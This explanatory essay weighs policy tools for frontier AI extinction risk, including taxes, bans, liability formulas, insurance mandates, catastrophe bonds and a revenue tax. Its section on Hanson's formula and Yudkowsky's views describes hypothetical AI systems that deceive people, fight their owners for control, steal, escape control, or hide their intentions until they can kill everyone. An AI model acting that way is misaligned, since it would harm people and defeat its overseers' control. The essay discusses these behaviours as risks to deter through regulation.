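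Some libertarians would not count a risk as a violation of anyone's rights. Murray Rothbard, an influential libertarian economist, would permit force only against threats that are "palpable, immediate, and direct". A possible extinction some years from now would not qualify. The reader who pointed this out saw it as a reason to reject Rothbard's rule, which would let someone gamble with the whole of humanity. Even so, Soares's argument fits only some versions of libertarianism.

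A charge can also hide who decided to close the industry. Legislators who ban frontier AI have to vote for the ban, and voters can hold them responsible. If they adopt a formula instead, they can leave the probability to an agency, whose estimate could then close the industry without any legislator voting to close it. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of $82 quadrillion and the agency raises its estimate of the annual risk from one in a million to one in 100,000. The charge rises from $82 billion, about three-quarters of the two companies' revenue, to $820 billion, nearly eight times that revenue.

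The American match tax did not have this problem, because Congress set the rate itself and openly wanted to end the trade. A legislature could do something similar for AI by requiring a vote before any charge that exceeds developers' revenue takes effect, so that it would be voting on a ban and using the calculation as evidence.

### Those who want an explicit ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction from AI, argues for an open prohibition in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He wants a treaty that would confine the specialised chips used for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He accepts that such a law depends on force, including an airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails, but he wants the force to be so predictable that everyone can avoid it. His 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments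 Isn’t Enough*, ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries.

A charge would be a poor substitute for such a ban. A government that charged its own military laboratory would only move money between its own accounts. A fixed charge would also weaken as companies grew, as the $100 billion premium from 2023 already has.

Yudkowsky also thinks that closing part of the industry achieves very little. Pigou's tax works well for coal because each plant that closes means less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and slightly less warming. But if 5 per cent of AI research stopped, he argues, deaths would not fall by 5 per cent, because the remaining researchers would reach superintelligence slightly later and everyone would still die. This argument assumes that superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. Someone who thinks a careful developer could build it safely would see more value in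 a charge that closed only the reckless developers.

Paying can also look like permission. One of Soares's readers, who had worked in law and insurance, described a furniture mover who destroyed a family's heirlooms and did not apologise, because "there are insurances for that". The insurer paid almost nothing, since old family possessions have little market value. Supporters of a ban might fear the same attitude from a developer that had paid its charge.

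Lawmakers could support a charge without agreeing that AI development should end, and developers who wanted to pay less would have to show that their systems were safe. But a charge, like a ban, would need a worldwide treaty to stop development everywhere, and governments would also have to agree on how likely extinction is and what value to put on it. Supporters of a ban would gain little from a charge unless it were much easier to pass in the first few countries.

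Extinction Bounties proposes deterring frontier AI development with fines on the people who do it, set far below the expected harm. It suggests roughly $1 million per person per day, payable to whoever catches them. It argues that talented researchers have many other careers open to them, so few would choose one that could bankrupt them within weeks. If 1,000 people at Anthropic had to pay, the fines would total $1 billion a day, more than five times the company's daily revenue. A fine for breaking a ban only has to be large enough to deter people, so setting it doesn't require estimating the probability of extinction.

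California's law on frontier AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. It limits financial penalties to $1 million, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). A single fine of that size would have almost no effect on a company like Anthropic, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### How much a smaller charge covers

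To make developers pay for danger without forcing them to close, several writers propose bounded charges that stay well below the full expected loss. Trout would instead base his fee on the estimated risk, so it could exceed developers' revenues.

For insurance, it is easy to calculate how much of the loss a bounded charge prices. A fair premium is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the most that the policy pays. A full charge is the same probability multiplied by the whole loss. The probability cancels out, so

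share of the loss priced = insurance cover ÷ total loss

If extinction is valued as a loss of $82 quadrillion, a policy that pays up to $10 billion covers about 12 cents of every $1 million lost. At the superforecasters' estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 a year, the fair premium for that policy would be $500,000 a year, while a charge for the full loss would be $4.1 trillion. The real premium would be even lower than $500,000, because no insurer would pay a claim after an extinction.

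The proposals therefore depend on smaller accidents. Their supporters hope that developers who take care to avoid a $10 billion disaster will also make extinction less likely.

### Hanson's formula

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson considers an AI that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control of it, a scenario known as "foom". He is less worried about this than many others are, and he dislikes policies that depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He wants a rule that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it is not.

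For every AI that escaped control and killed everyone, Hanson expects many that would fail along the way, for example because their owners caught them hiding their plans. He would make owners pay extra damages when such an AI hurts somebody, whether or not they had been careless. The damages D are

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims. M is a fixed sum above zero, and F is a number above 1. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

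- the AI was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Hanson doesn't set values for M and F. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 2. If a general-purpose AI agent deceives a bank and steals $5 million, four conditions apply and the owner owes $6 million × 2^4, or $96 million. If the owner had also failed to monitor the agent properly, a fifth condition would apply and the bill would double to $192 million. An owner can halve its possible bill by eliminating one condition, without knowing the probability of extinction.

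F determines how much of the extinction risk the formula covers. Suppose an AI does $100 million of harm in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction, an expected loss of $82 trillion. Suppose also that all eight conditions apply and M is $10 million. If F is 2, the damages are $28 billion, or about $340 per $1 million of expected loss. If F is 3, they are about $720 billion, or $8,800 per $1 million. If F is about 5.4, the damages match the expected loss, but no developer could pay them. Hanson would require liability insurance when damages might exceed an owner's wealth, so his formula could also shut developers down if legislators chose a high F.

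Weil said on AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would. Many of the conditions are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether an AI was improving itself enough to count. He also sees no reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. An AI that fights its owner for control is surely a stronger warning than one that can do many tasks, as most chatbots can. Weil's own formula tracks the danger more closely but, unlike Hanson's, requires a jury to estimate the probability of extinction.

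Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic than Hanson, said he could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. He has also warned that a superhuman AI may hide its intentions until it is ready to kill everyone. If so, there might be no failed attempts to punish under Hanson's formula.

### McCluskey's change of mind

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, first thought Hanson's proposal amounted to a near-total ban, but later saw it as a modest improvement on any ban or pause governments were likely to adopt. He would require the most ambitious laboratories everywhere to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He expects insurers, whose own money would be at stake, to study the risks more carefully than politicians or committees of industry representatives would.

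McCluskey guessed how the requirement would turn out if countries agreed to impose it:

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers refuse cover and courts keep raising damages |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large training runs stop for a year to five years, but some developers evade the rule |
| The outcome he hopes for | 10% | Development slows by a year or two and safety research increases |
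| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford insurance |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Developers pay, or avoid paying, and carry on |

He still gives some kind of ban a 60 per cent chance, but he no longer expects it to be complete. He doubts that any law could separate dangerous software from safe software, just as the people who wrote taxi and hotel laws failed to anticipate Uber and Airbnb. The most reckless developers might be the ones the law missed, so he is not sure that an incomplete ban would make people safer. He puts the chance of an important safety benefit at only 5 per cent, which he considers a lot given the stakes.

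In the outcome he hopes for, insurers first ask for more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later they sell one for $5 billion, and six months after that, several for $3 billion each. These prices make sense only if the cover is near the top of his range, since nobody would pay $10 billion for $10 billion of cover. A $3 billion premium would have been 73 times Anthropic's 2023 revenue but is now about 4 per cent of its yearly revenue, so the requirement might no longer close the company.

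Even $100 billion of insurance would cover only about $1.20 of every $1 million of an $82 quadrillion loss. McCluskey guesses that liability would supply a tenth of the ideal incentive, far more than that share would justify. He reasons that developers do not want to die either, so the managers of a responsible laboratory would not knowingly train a system with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He worries more about an overconfident laboratory. Its insurer might see a 5 per cent chance that the system starts a minor war, while McCluskey sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction. If the war would cost $100 billion, the premium would be at least $5 billion, which might persuade the laboratory to wait.

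This is a good argument for making developers insure against disasters that people would survive. It does not help if insurers are as overconfident as the developers, or if the precautions that prevent a minor war do little to prevent extinction.

### The largest insurable sum

Weil's insurance requirement has a similar limit, either the $10 billion that insurers now offer or the $1 trillion in his original paper. He said on AXRP that he would start with the lower figure and raise it for any developer that managed to buy more. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harms up to that amount and punitive damages with anything above it.

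Insurance cover of $1 trillion would price in about $12 of every $1 million of an $82 quadrillion loss. Pricing in the rest would depend on punitive damages after near misses. With a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, those damages could in theory raise the total to $1 quadrillion, or $12,000 of every $1 million. With $10 billion of cover and only ten near misses per catastrophe, the total would be $100 billion, or $1.20 of every $1 million. Weil adds in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that a developer cannot be held liable for publishing research that helps its rivals catch up and leads everyone to take less care.

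Weil suggested on AXRP that regulators could require enough insurance to cover the worst harm a system might do. For a system that might cause extinction, that would mean $82 quadrillion of cover, which nobody sells. A regulator would have to either lower the requirement to what insurers offer or accept that it had banned the system. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance alone will not make companies pay for the harm they cause, since a company that does not owe damages has little to insure against.

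### Catastrophe bonds

Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers. A developer would issue a catastrophe bond, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate fund would hold the investors' money, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a specified AI disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money.

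Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2 per cent of the fund in an average year. Investors in unfamiliar risks expect to earn several times their average loss on top of it, so the yearly payment would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the fund could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

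The initial fund would cover less than 1 cent of every $1 million of an $82 quadrillion loss. It would also cover little of the loss from disasters that most people would survive. If a million people died, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the fund could pay only $1 of every $20,000.

Each developer's payment would depend on an independent index of catastrophic risk, and those with better safety practices would pay less. But if a better rating halved the $10 million payment, Anthropic would save $5 million a year, less than its revenue per employee. The rating might do more good through investors, who would want developers to publish information about their risks and allow outside inspections.

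Reti and Weil write that if the bonds did not sell at plausible prices, this would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. Soares treats an unaffordable premium in much the same way. But investors might stay away for other reasons. An AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares, so the bonds would lose money when investors could least afford it. Their price would also not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would have no use for the money afterward.

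### A tax that cannot exceed revenue

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, propose a tax that by design can never be larger than a developer's revenue:

T = R × M

R is the revenue from an AI system, and M measures how much the system's effects conflict with what people want, from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (complete conflict). To calculate M, Konya and colleagues would continually ask a representative sample of humanity what kind of future they want, and use AI to compare the answers with each system's likely effects. Nobody has yet built such a measure for the whole world.

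At an M of 0.1, OpenAI and Anthropic would together owe $10.8 billion a year. If the two companies created all of the risk that the superforecasters estimated, the charge would equal about $2,600 for every $1 million of the expected loss. The incentive would be much stronger than with the bonds, because each reduction of 0.01 in M would save the companies about $1.1 billion a year.

A tax below revenue can still close a company. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin is 15 per cent, so an M above 0.15 would exceed its adjusted profit. OpenAI already loses money and would lose more at any M above zero. The tax would also miss some of the most dangerous systems, since a developer earns no revenue from an unreleased model and would owe nothing on it even if it escaped.

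Konya and colleagues limit their formula to systems below superintelligence, so it leaves out the case in which a full charge would be largest. They write that the harm from a misaligned superintelligence arguably tends towards infinity and that nobody knows what an infinite tax would look like. They suggest a licence instead, which would let a government imprison people who release a dangerous system rather than just make the release unprofitable.

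### What a limit leaves unpriced

| Proposal | Cover or payment | Priced per $1 million, loss of $82 quadrillion | Priced per $1 million, loss of $2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bonds at first | $500 million | Under 1 cent | 25 cents |
| Catastrophe bonds later | $5 billion | 6 cents | $2.50 |
| Largest policies today | $10 billion | 12 cents | $5 |
| McCluskey's upper figure | $100 billion | $1.20 | $50 |
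| Ceiling in Weil's paper | $1 trillion | $12 | $500 |
| Hanson's formula, F = 2 | $28 billion | $340 | $14,000 |
| Revenue tax, M = 0.1 | $10.8 billion a year | $2,600 | $108,000 |

The last two rows use the probabilities assumed above, one in 1,000 for Hanson's near miss and one in 20,000 a year for the tax. If the true risk were ten times higher, those two proposals would charge for only a tenth as much of the loss.

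A bounded charge keeps developers open by leaving most of the expected loss unpriced, and no design can avoid this. If extinction is valued as a loss of $82 quadrillion and the two companies create all of the risk that superforecasters estimate, a charge equal to the companies' entire revenue would cover only about $26,000 of every $1 million of expected loss. If the loss is valued at $2 quadrillion, the same charge would cover all of it. The conflict between charging for the full expected loss and keeping the industry open therefore depends heavily on how a government values extinction.

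A bounded charge can still reward partial progress, because the developer keeps operating and pays less with each improvement, provided that somebody can measure it. A full charge offers no such reward while it keeps the developer shut down.

A government could try to combine the two by charging the full $4.1 trillion and giving the companies a fixed credit of the same amount. They would owe nothing at first and would earn $41 billion for each 1 per cent reduction in the risk. But a 1 per cent error in estimating the risk would also change the payment by $41 billion, about what OpenAI earns in a year.

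A limit also protects developers from bad estimates, as Soares's critics wanted. Suppose an official wrongly puts the annual chance of disaster at 10 per cent. If cover is limited to $10 billion, the mistake costs a developer about $1 billion a year. With a full charge on an $82 quadrillion loss, the developer would owe $8.2 quadrillion and have to close.

Soares would object that the limit also protects developers when the estimate is right. At the superforecasters' estimate, a $10 billion limit on AI liability would give developers a subsidy of $4.1 trillion a year, by the definition the Congressional Budget Office applies to nuclear operators. The developers would pay $500,000.
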